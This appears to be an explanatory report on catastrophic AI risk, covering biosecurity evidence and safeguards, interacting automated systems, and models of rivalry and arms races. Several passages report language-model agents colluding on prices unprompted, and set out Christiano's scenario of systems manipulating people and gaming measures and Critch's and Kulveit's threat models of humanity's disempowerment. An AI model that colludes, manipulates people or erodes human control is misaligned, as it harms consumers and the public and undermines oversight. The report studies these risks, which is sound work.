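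Other results were more favourable to the models. Of the participants who had language models, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling, though some benefit is most likely.

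So few people succeeded that, if the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also left out parts of the work, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials. It is still much better evidence than a written test. OpenAI's o3 model, which the participants could use, had outperformed 94% of specialists on a written test of troubleshooting virology problems, yet novices using models of this quality mostly failed in the laboratory.

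Developers have been more worried, and in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models as a precaution. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger protection, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for its precautions with GPT-5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study Anthropic published, in which models without safeguards helped substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon.

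These statements don't contradict the trial, because failing to rule something out is different from finding it. The participants had access to Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. But general models have improved a great deal since 2025, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences, which was one of the main weaknesses in the trial. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

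### Why design is one step among several

To cause harm with a chemical or biological design, someone has to obtain materials, build the design, test whether it works, produce enough of it and release it. A failure at any step can end the project, so better design alone may not increase the risk much.

Suppose a project has five independent steps and a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing all five is about 3%. A design tool that made one step certain would raise that chance to about 6%. A general assistant that improved the odds at every step from 50% to 70% would raise it to about 17%. These figures are invented, and real steps are not independent, because a skilled group tends to be good at all of them. But the example shows how modest help with every step could matter more than perfect help with one.

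The calculation leaves out severity, where Sandbrink expects design tools to matter most. A group that can already carry out the other steps would gain little from a chatbot's advice, but could do far more damage with a worse pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which models generated designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. If such designs worked, narrow tools would be dangerous mainly in the hands of governments and a few expert groups, and general models mainly in the hands of the much larger number of people who currently lack the skill.

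### General agents that operate specialised tools

Sandbrink expected the risks from general systems and design tools to combine. Design tools are hard for outsiders to use. A student who wants a protein that sticks to a tumour must choose the right program, prepare the data, run the program, and judge which of a thousand results are worth testing. A general agent could do all of this from a description of the aim in ordinary language, so neither the student nor someone with a harmful aim would need to understand the tool.

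Researchers already combine biological models with general reasoning models and agents for legitimate research, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid progress in this work. Agents can also operate some laboratory equipment. Robots might eventually replace some of the manual skill that Hong's participants lacked, although a robot that works well in an organised laboratory is of little use to someone without a laboratory.

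Nobody knows how much these connections increase the danger. Researchers usually test one tool at a time, so their results are weak evidence about an agent using several. They also disagree about whether AI mainly makes experts faster or gives beginners abilities they did not have. Hong's trial supports the first view for 2025 models, since its participants often could not tell good advice from bad. An agent that checked its own results with a specialised program would depend less on its user's judgement.

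An agent and a design tool could be dangerous together without either being AGI or having goals of its own, because both could be doing exactly what their user wants. Training agents to refuse dangerous requests would therefore help more than training them to obey.

### Safeguards for biological models

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. But many biological tools come from universities that publish the whole model, so anyone can run a copy in private. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. A survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Another study judged 23% of the best-performing tools to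 have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools, were fully open source.

One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly when they tested it on proteins from human viruses. But Evo 2 is open, so its developers cannot control what others train it on later. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that it is unclear whether a model needs data on a specific group of viruses to design a virus in that group or could extrapolate from other viruses.

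Bloomfield and colleagues propose stricter controls on access to data that would teach a model to make viruses spread more easily or resist treatment. They compare this to the biosafety levels that already restrict work on pathogens such as Ebola to certain laboratories. More than 100 researchers have backed efforts to prevent misuse of biological AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the proposed data controls would leave most biological data open. The controls would do little about data that people have already downloaded, so they matter most for data from experiments that nobody has done yet.

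Managed access means that a developer keeps the model and decides who may use it. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaProteo, which designs proteins, to selected researchers. Urbina and Ekins proposed checking users' credentials and limiting how many molecules they can request. These measures would stop casual misuse, but a government could easily find a scientist with the right credentials. Honest researchers at less well-known institutions may also find it harder to get access.

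Screening DNA orders works regardless of which software produced the design. Checking orders against a database of known dangers is less useful when the design is new, so *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence would do. The paper recommends starting with toxins, because their effects are easier to predict than those of a whole pathogen.

The weakness of screening is that it is still largely voluntary. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that governments should make it mandatory, and welcomed an American executive order that would have required federally funded researchers to buy screened DNA. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. According to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on screening. Such rules would probably reduce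 the risk from design tools more than restrictions on the tools themselves would, since a government can inspect a DNA company much more easily than it can find every copy of a program.

### Whether an engineered pandemic could be existential

A skilled group could use narrow tools for the design work, while a novice would also need general AI or expert help. The harm could reach a large scale because infection spreads from person to person. If each infected person infected two others every five days, the thirtieth round of infections, after 150 days, would include about a billion people. A drone swarm would need at least one drone per person to harm that many. Real epidemics slow down before they reach this size because people become immune or avoid each other.

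Sandbrink thinks designed pathogens could pose an existential threat. Some biologists believe that natural pathogens face an evolutionary trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts, and he suggests that design tools might remove it. Both the trade-off and the tools' ability to remove it are hypotheses. He considers bioterrorism with such a pathogen unlikely, since very few people would want to do it and it would still take great skill.

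Recovery should be easier after a pandemic than after a nuclear war, because a disease leaves farms, factories and libraries standing. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people within a few years, and European society survived. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, and it would have fewer people to infect as it went on. But modern societies depend on specialists far more than medieval ones did, and 80 million scattered survivors might not be able to run a power grid.

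Forecasters disagree much more about engineered pandemics than about nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament that produced the nuclear forecasts, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.8% that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity before 2100, and 0.01% that one would cause extinction. Specialists gave 3% and 1%. The superforecasters' estimates imply that roughly one such catastrophe in 80 would end in extinction, while the specialists' imply one in three. The specialists may know more about what biology allows, or they may overrate the danger they have chosen to study. If the specialists are right, engineered pandemics are nearly twice as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, although they are less likely to kill more than a tenth of humanity.

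Governments made biological weapons long before AI, so AI would add to an existing danger. It also helps with defence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. But a vaccine still takes months to test and manufacture, and an attacker could choose when to attack. Measures that work against any airborne disease, such as cleaner indoor air and regular testing for unfamiliar pathogens, avoid this delay because they can be in place before anyone knows what the next pathogen is or whether someone designed it.

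## Automated systems that interact without central control

Several systems can do harm together even when nobody is malicious and each system does exactly what its owner set it up to do. The worst version is multipolar failure, a catastrophe that results from competition or interaction among several actors or systems, whether or not anyone intends it.

### A textbook for $23.7 million

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why by watching the prices change, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

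Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not have the book. If someone ordered it, bordeebook could buy profnath's copy and still make a profit.

Either rule makes sense alone. Together they multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684 in every round, a rise of about 27%. The dearer copy cost about $2.2 million when Eisen's laboratory first saw it, so its price after *n* more rounds was:

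price = $2.198 million × 1.2684ⁿ

Ten rounds of increases brought the price to its peak of $23.7 million on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. If the climb had started from about $135, it would have taken 51 rounds, or roughly seven weeks.

The price grows whenever the two multipliers multiply to more than 1, so any markup over 0.17% would have made it climb. The large markup only made the climb faster. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own program alone, because the problem also depended on the other seller's multiplier. Either seller could have prevented it by setting a maximum price.

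### The Flash Crash

Financial markets connect many more programs, which trade much faster. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints their summary.

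The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors can sell it to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market. In New York time, events went as follows:

1. *2:32 p.m.* A mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. News about European debt had already unsettled the market, and the value of offers to buy the E-mini had fallen by 55% since the morning. The company's program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
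2. *Up to 2:41.* High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300.
3. *2:41 to 2:44.* The high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Trading volume rose, so the company's program sold faster. The E-mini fell by 3%, and traders who bought it cheaply sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.
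4. *2:45:13 to 2:45:27.* High-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.
5. *2:45:28.* An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.
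6. *Until about 3:00.* Many firms' programs had stopped trading shares because prices had moved too far. Some orders to sell at any price therefore met only placeholder offers, and shares changed hands for as little as a cent. Others sold for as much as $100,000.

The selling program was dangerous because it tied its sales to trading volume. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program aims to sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the program aims to sell 4,500, even though no new buyers want to keep them. The sale on 6 May took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had used human traders as well as programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

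*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange carried out no trades until an auction had set a new starting price. This gave buyers time to respond. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were rising, which suggests that the pause helped by interrupting the interaction between programs, without removing the original seller.

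In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

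The role of Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, is also disputed. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to charges that he had contributed to the crash (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016). His plea is better evidence of his legal responsibility than of what caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues had already found it highly unlikely that his orders caused it, because they were far from the current price and orders of that kind had little or no effect on later prices.

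High-frequency traders, who are also often blamed for the crash, were following their usual strategies, which never involved holding enough contracts to absorb the mutual fund's sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' buying and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous three days. Together with more traditional intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

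Society recovered easily. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the main indices closed about 3% below the previous day's close. Fixed rules about price, volume and holdings can explain most of what went wrong, so the programs involved did not need to be intelligent.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Programs can also harm people by cooperating too well. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much future profit each price would bring in each situation. A situation here is the set of prices that the firms charged recently. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes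 tries one at random. After each round it updates one entry in its table:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to the future. Suppose the old estimate is 50, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. If the program earns 6 and the best estimate in the next situation is 60, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (6 + 0.95 × 60) = 51.3. In this way, a program can learn that a high price leads to profitable situations, even if it has no concept of a competitor.

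The programs consistently learned to charge much more than competing firms would, though somewhat less than a monopolist. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, then both gradually returned to the high price. For example, if both firms earn 10 per round at the high price, a firm that undercuts the other might earn 15 in one round, then 5 in each of two rounds of punishment. It would earn 25 over the three rounds, compared with 30 if it had kept its price high.

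The punishment matters because high prices alone do not prove collusion. In an earlier experiment, programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a rival, also kept prices high, perhaps because they had failed to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues' programs were close to the best response to each other, so a firm would have little reason to replace its program. Collusion weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four firms.

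The main weakness of the experiment is that learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 200,000 rounds would take almost 23 years. A firm could train the program in a simulation first, but a real competitor might not behave like the simulated one.

Language models don't have this problem, because their developers have already trained them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of language-model agents in plain language to maximise long-term profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not otherwise communicate, and nothing in the instructions suggested colluding or avoiding a price war. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The result also held for GPT-5.2 in the paper's August 2026 version.

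Small changes in the agents' instructions made a large difference. Both sets of instructions told the agents to focus on long-term profit, but the first repeated this while the second mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. An official reading either set would have had no obvious reason to forbid it. Prices were high under both, but under the first the firms earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would. To test whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset some simulations and inserted reasoning about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

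Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of each of several products to supply, and divided the market among themselves. Dividing the market this way is harder to notice than charging identical prices, because each firm could appear to have specialised for ordinary business reasons.

Some evidence comes from German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues inferred from price patterns which stations used pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted it. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, and these programs can produce similar results without one. Higher prices are far less serious than a global catastrophe, though, and the narrow program in Calvano's experiment and the general model in Fish's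 caused much the same harm.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures among AI systems into three types:

- *Miscoordination* happens when systems with the same goal fail to act together. Two self-driving cars might both try to let an ambulance through, but if one has learned to pull left and the other to pull right, they could block the road.
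- *Conflict* happens when systems with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would benefit them. Programs that manage neighbouring farms could each pump water for their own owner until the shared well runs dry.
- *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, as in the pricing experiments.

Better cooperation between systems would reduce the first two and could make the third worse. This complicates Drexler's proposal to have independent AI services check one another's work, because checking only helps if the services do not cooperate to hide faults.

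The Flash Crash doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, because the traders had no common goal to coordinate on and there was no secret cooperation. One of the seven risk factors in Hammond and colleagues' report, destabilising dynamics, explains it better. In these dynamics, systems' responses to each other amplify a disturbance. Arguments that interacting systems could end humanity rely mostly on another of the factors, selection pressure.

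### From markets to the loss of human control

The first of two parts in AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a gradual failure that begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. For example, a police force wants to prevent crime, but reported crime is easier to measure. Machine learning is good at improving a measurable score by trial and error, so a system trained to reduce reported crime might at first recommend better patrols and later recommend discouraging victims from filing reports.

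Christiano imagines this happening throughout society. Companies become more profitable by manipulating customers and regulators, while investors believe their money is doing good because their advisers are skilled at giving that impression. People sometimes notice a problem and add a new measure, but the systems get better at satisfying that measure too. Eventually, human reasoning can no longer compete with systematic manipulation, and people lose most of their influence over the future. That would be an existential catastrophe, though Christiano does not present this first part as a story about extinction.

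In his essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, co-author of the work on prepotent AI, describes how interacting automated systems could cause human extinction. In his scenario, automated companies form a "production web" and trade mostly with one another. As they make more and more goods, they gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

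Critch thinks it is a mistake to look for a single responsible company or system. If a company refuses to automate, a competitor takes its customers, so the outcome hardly depends on what any one company decides. Suppose automated companies produce 1% of the world's output and grow by 10% a year, while the rest grow by 2%. Automated companies would produce half of everything after about 61 years. If they grew by 30% a year, it would take about 19 years. No one would have to choose this result, though in the slower case governments would have about 60 years to notice the change.

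*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains why governments might fail to respond. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work, people lose the influence they had from being able to withhold it. The effects can reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that taxes those companies has less reason to listen to voters. According to the paper, this could permanently disempower humanity without any sudden jump in AI's abilities or any system deliberately seizing power.

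Governments with large oil revenues are some evidence for this argument, since many of them depend little on taxpayers and give citizens little say. Norway is a counterexample, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Another reason for doubt is that rich countries spend a great deal on retired people, who do little paid work. But retired people can vote, and younger workers expect to retire, so retired people are in a stronger position than a whole population whose labour nobody needs.

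### Where the production web stops being narrow

The production web begins with ordinary business software. The table breaks Critch's story into stages and shows what each one would require.

| Stage | What the software must do | Could narrow systems do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers use software for advice | Analyse cash flow, work schedules and staff messages | Mostly, with separate programs for separate jobs |
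| Software directs the staff | Give instructions, settle disputes and handle exceptions | Only in routine work |
| Companies replace nearly all staff, including executives | Deal with law, suppliers, engineering and unexpected problems | No |
| Automated companies supply each other | Keep whole chains of mines, factories and power stations running | No |
| Governments try and fail to regain control | Negotiate, lobby and find ways around new rules | No |
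| Companies exhaust what people need to live | Extract water, clear land and release waste | Yes, for the physical work alone |

Narrow programs already handle parts of the first two stages. Delivery companies use software to plan drivers' routes, and warehouses use it to assign tasks. Linked narrow systems still count as narrow, so in principle a company could run on hundreds of them. But each program would deal only with the situations it was built for. Today, if a new export law bankrupted a supplier, a person would read the law, find another supplier and persuade the engineers to accept a different part. To replace that person, the company would need software that could do all of this, in every department, for problems nobody had listed in advance.

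The scenario therefore involves general AI by the third stage, when companies run themselves. It does not require a superintelligence or a single power-seeking system, so it is an alternative to the usual account of misaligned AGI. But it doesn't show that narrow AI could cause extinction. Narrow machines could clear the last farmland, but they would still depend on people, who need food, to operate and repair the economy that supports them.

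Critch also mentions that atmospheric oxygen could run out. It would do so very slowly, since burning all known fossil fuels would use up only a few per cent of it. Farmland and fresh water are much more plausible limits.

### Whether aligned systems would warn their owners

In the discussion after Critch's essay, Christiano replied that the production web seemed to depend on a failure of alignment. A system that did what its owners wanted would tell them that their company was helping to destroy the water supply. Most shareholders would put their survival ahead of profit, so they would order the company to stop. On this view, learning how to align one system with one person would remove most of the danger.

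Companies that have been accurately warned of a danger can still have a competitive incentive to contribute to it. Suppose 100 companies share ownership of a water supply, and each can earn $1 million by draining part of it, which does $5 million of damage spread equally among them. A company that drains water gains $1 million and bears only $50,000 of the damage it causes, so draining is profitable whatever the others do. If all 100 do it, each gains $1 million but loses $5 million.

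In the same example, all the owners would be better off under an enforced agreement not to drain the water, and aligned systems could help negotiate it and detect cheating. Governments reached a similar agreement in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Agreement was easier than it has been for fossil fuels because few companies made those chemicals and substitutes were available. Restricting an economy that everyone depended on would be more like restricting fossil fuels.

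Christiano's reply is more convincing about extinction than about disempowerment. Owners have strong reason to prevent an outcome that kills them, and years to do it, but much less reason to prevent one in which they stay rich and everyone else loses influence. A system perfectly aligned with its owner would not necessarily protect people who own nothing, which is why Kulveit and colleagues don't think aligning individual systems would be enough.

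### How much harm narrow systems could do together

Narrow systems are enough to cause price spirals, market crashes and collusion. These failures grow large because the systems are connected and act quickly, so a disturbance can spread before anyone understands it. A similar failure in an electricity grid could cause more physical harm. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio failed after touching trees, and a software fault prevented alarms from alerting the control room. Safety devices elsewhere then disconnected lines and power stations to protect them from damage, which pushed more current onto the remaining lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

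Most people who lost power had it back within a few days, because safety devices had protected the equipment engineers needed to restart the grid. A much larger failure that cut off power, payments and food deliveries in many countries at once could be a global catastrophe. Like a cyberattack on the same services, though, it would not stop survivors from rebuilding.

These dangers are older than modern AI. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, partly because investors were using strategies that sold automatically as prices dropped. AI can automate decisions that once needed a person, so more of these feedback loops can run without anyone watching. Pauses and price limits are simple protections against the narrow versions, but only someone with authority over the whole system can impose them. An exchange has that authority over its traders, but only Amazon had it over the two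 booksellers' prices.

Recovery from a production web would be much harder because people would depend on it. A government could order automated companies to close, but if those companies supplied most of the food, medicine and electricity, closing them might kill more people in a month than leaving them open would. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring essential industries to keep enough trained staff to run basic services without AI. Every company would save money by employing fewer staff than the rule required, so enforcement would need inspectors who do not rely on the companies' own software.

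## Rival powers equipped with AI

Several countries with powerful AI could bring about a catastrophe even if every system worked as designed and people made all the important decisions. Governments can stop companies from draining a shared water supply, but no higher authority can stop governments from harming each other. In this kind of multipolar failure, AI gives people new reasons to start a war or deploy an unsafe system, rather than taking power away from them as in the usual account of misaligned AGI.

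### Structural risk

Discussions of AI risk often recognise only accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) adds structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Replacing a careless engineer or a malicious user might prevent an accident or misuse, but it would make little difference to a structural risk, because anyone in the same position would face the same pressures. The paper compares this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

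The First World War is a historical example. Armies depended on interlocking railway timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive governments into a general war, even though the trains worked properly and nobody misused them.

AI could create similar pressure by making a country's nuclear forces easier to find. It could also do so by helping hackers more than it helps defenders, which would give governments more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis began.

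Competition can also make AI less safe. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, even though it had detected her early enough to brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

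The Uber crash was also an accident, so the categories overlap. The idea of structural risk is most useful for choosing a remedy, since dismissing the engineers would have left their replacements under the same pressure. Predicting when pressure will lead to disaster requires a more precise account of what rivals want and what they can promise each other.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is usually a peaceful deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a deal, even when they agree completely about who is stronger.

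Suppose countries A and B divide a good worth 1 in every period. Each would have a 50% chance of winning a war now, and the winner would keep the good permanently. From the next period on, AI will raise A's chance to 80%. War costs each side 0.1 per period, and both countries value each period at 90% of the one before, so a permanent income of 1 is worth 10 in total. B reasons as follows:

1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 4.0 in total.
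2. Fighting after the shift would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period. A will know this and offer B exactly 0.1, which B will accept.
3. The most A can give B before the shift is the whole good for one period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.9.
4. Since 4.0 is more than 1.9, B attacks.

A permanent equal split would be worth 5.0 to each country, more than either expects from war. A would promise one, but nothing could make it keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon emphasises that B fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect an attack.

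In general, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor (0.9) and c is B's total cost of war (0.1 × 10 = 1). With these numbers, peace is stable only if A's later chance is no more than about 57%.

The limit depends on who makes the offers. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining country, B, makes them. A then receives only as much as it could gain by fighting, and B keeps whatever the two save by avoiding war. Applied to the same example, this assumption raises the limit to about 77%.

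| A's later chance of winning | Peace is worth to B, if A makes the offers | Peace is worth to B, if B makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.15 | 5.95 |
| 60% | 3.70 | 5.50 |
| 70% | 2.80 | 4.60 |
| 80% | 1.90 | 3.70 |

B attacks wherever peace is worth less than 4.0. A rise to 80% therefore leads to war in both versions.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose from 50% to 80% in five equal steps, one per period, B would never gain by attacking, even with A making the offers. But A would have to give B 94% of the good in the first period and at least 70% until the last step. Few governments could persuade their citizens to give that much to a rival no stronger than they are.

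The cost of war matters most when it is high enough to deter an attack. If war cost B more than 0.4 per period, fighting now would be worth less than 1 in total, and B would prefer one good period followed by nothing. Countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons are roughly in this position, because a war between them could cost more than anything they might win. The model therefore predicts preventive war mainly against countries that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, or where a new technology threatens to remove that ability.

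Commitment can also fail when striking first is a large advantage. Suppose A would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if B did. With war still costing each side 0.1 per period, A would need at least 0.55 of the good to refrain from attacking, and B would need at least 0.50. No division can satisfy both, because these shares add up to more than the whole good. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, since the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace with the same military technology for years. He thinks such advantages are more likely to make a deal harder to find than to rule one out.

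Powell adds that peace can be too expensive to maintain. In this example, two equal countries would both do better by fighting if each had to spend more than 0.1 per period on weapons to deter the other, and the winner of a war could stop spending. An open-ended AI arms race could also make war the better option, even if neither side pulled ahead.

### Racing to deploy first

Rivals can also cause a disaster without fighting. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

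A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than willingness to take risks.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that μ is 2 and e is 1. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, which is worth 0.005 × s. The cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely if the team would have won anyway. With five teams, each has a one in five chance of winning, so the expected loss is 0.002. The gain equals the loss when s is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With only two teams, the expected loss is 0.005, so cutting safety never produces a net gain.

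The table applies their formulas with μ still at 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information increases the danger here because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead. But more competitors or more information don't always increase the danger. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to beat four others. Nobody has measured μ or e for a real race, so these percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

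Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that governments already in a race would not slow down, however bad the possible disaster. Suppose that winning safely is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and either country's system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 to each country. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, while letting the rival deploy is worth −200. Deploying is better by 80, and still would be if the disaster were worth −1,000,000, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever country deploys.

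The harm from a disaster cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway and its system is just as dangerous. If each country expected the other to wait, waiting would be worth 0 and neither would want to deploy. Tan suggests making developers liable for the damage or having the winner share the prize with the loser. Equal sharing would remove the advantage of going first in this example, but the winner would have to keep its promise to share, which brings back the commitment problem.

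### Which assumptions need AGI

Both race models assume that the winner takes everything and that a disaster hurts everyone. These assumptions fit a superintelligence that gives its owner control of the world. They fit narrow military systems much less well, although Tan suggests that autonomous weapons might have the same structure. A country that fields better target-recognition software usually gains a temporary advantage, because its rivals can copy the software or learn to fool it. If the software mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, the country that rushed it into use suffers most, which gives it a reason to test more carefully.

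The incentive to cut safety applies to narrow systems when skipping precautions makes them faster or cheaper. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. A narrow system could also cause a shared disaster if it gave a false warning of nuclear attack. Races over early warning and tracking therefore fit the model better than races over most weapons.

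The commitment problem requires a large, fast change in power that a rival can foresee, whether the cause is AGI or something else.

### What happened when power shifted before

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon cites this as evidence that the preventive motive matters, but the claim covers only the causes of wars that happened. To learn how often a shift in power leads to war, we would also have to count the shifts that passed peacefully.

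The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. The figure depends on which cases he included, and most of them predate nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949, and neither superpower attacked China before its first nuclear test in 1964. Countries have been more willing to attack weaker opponents. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

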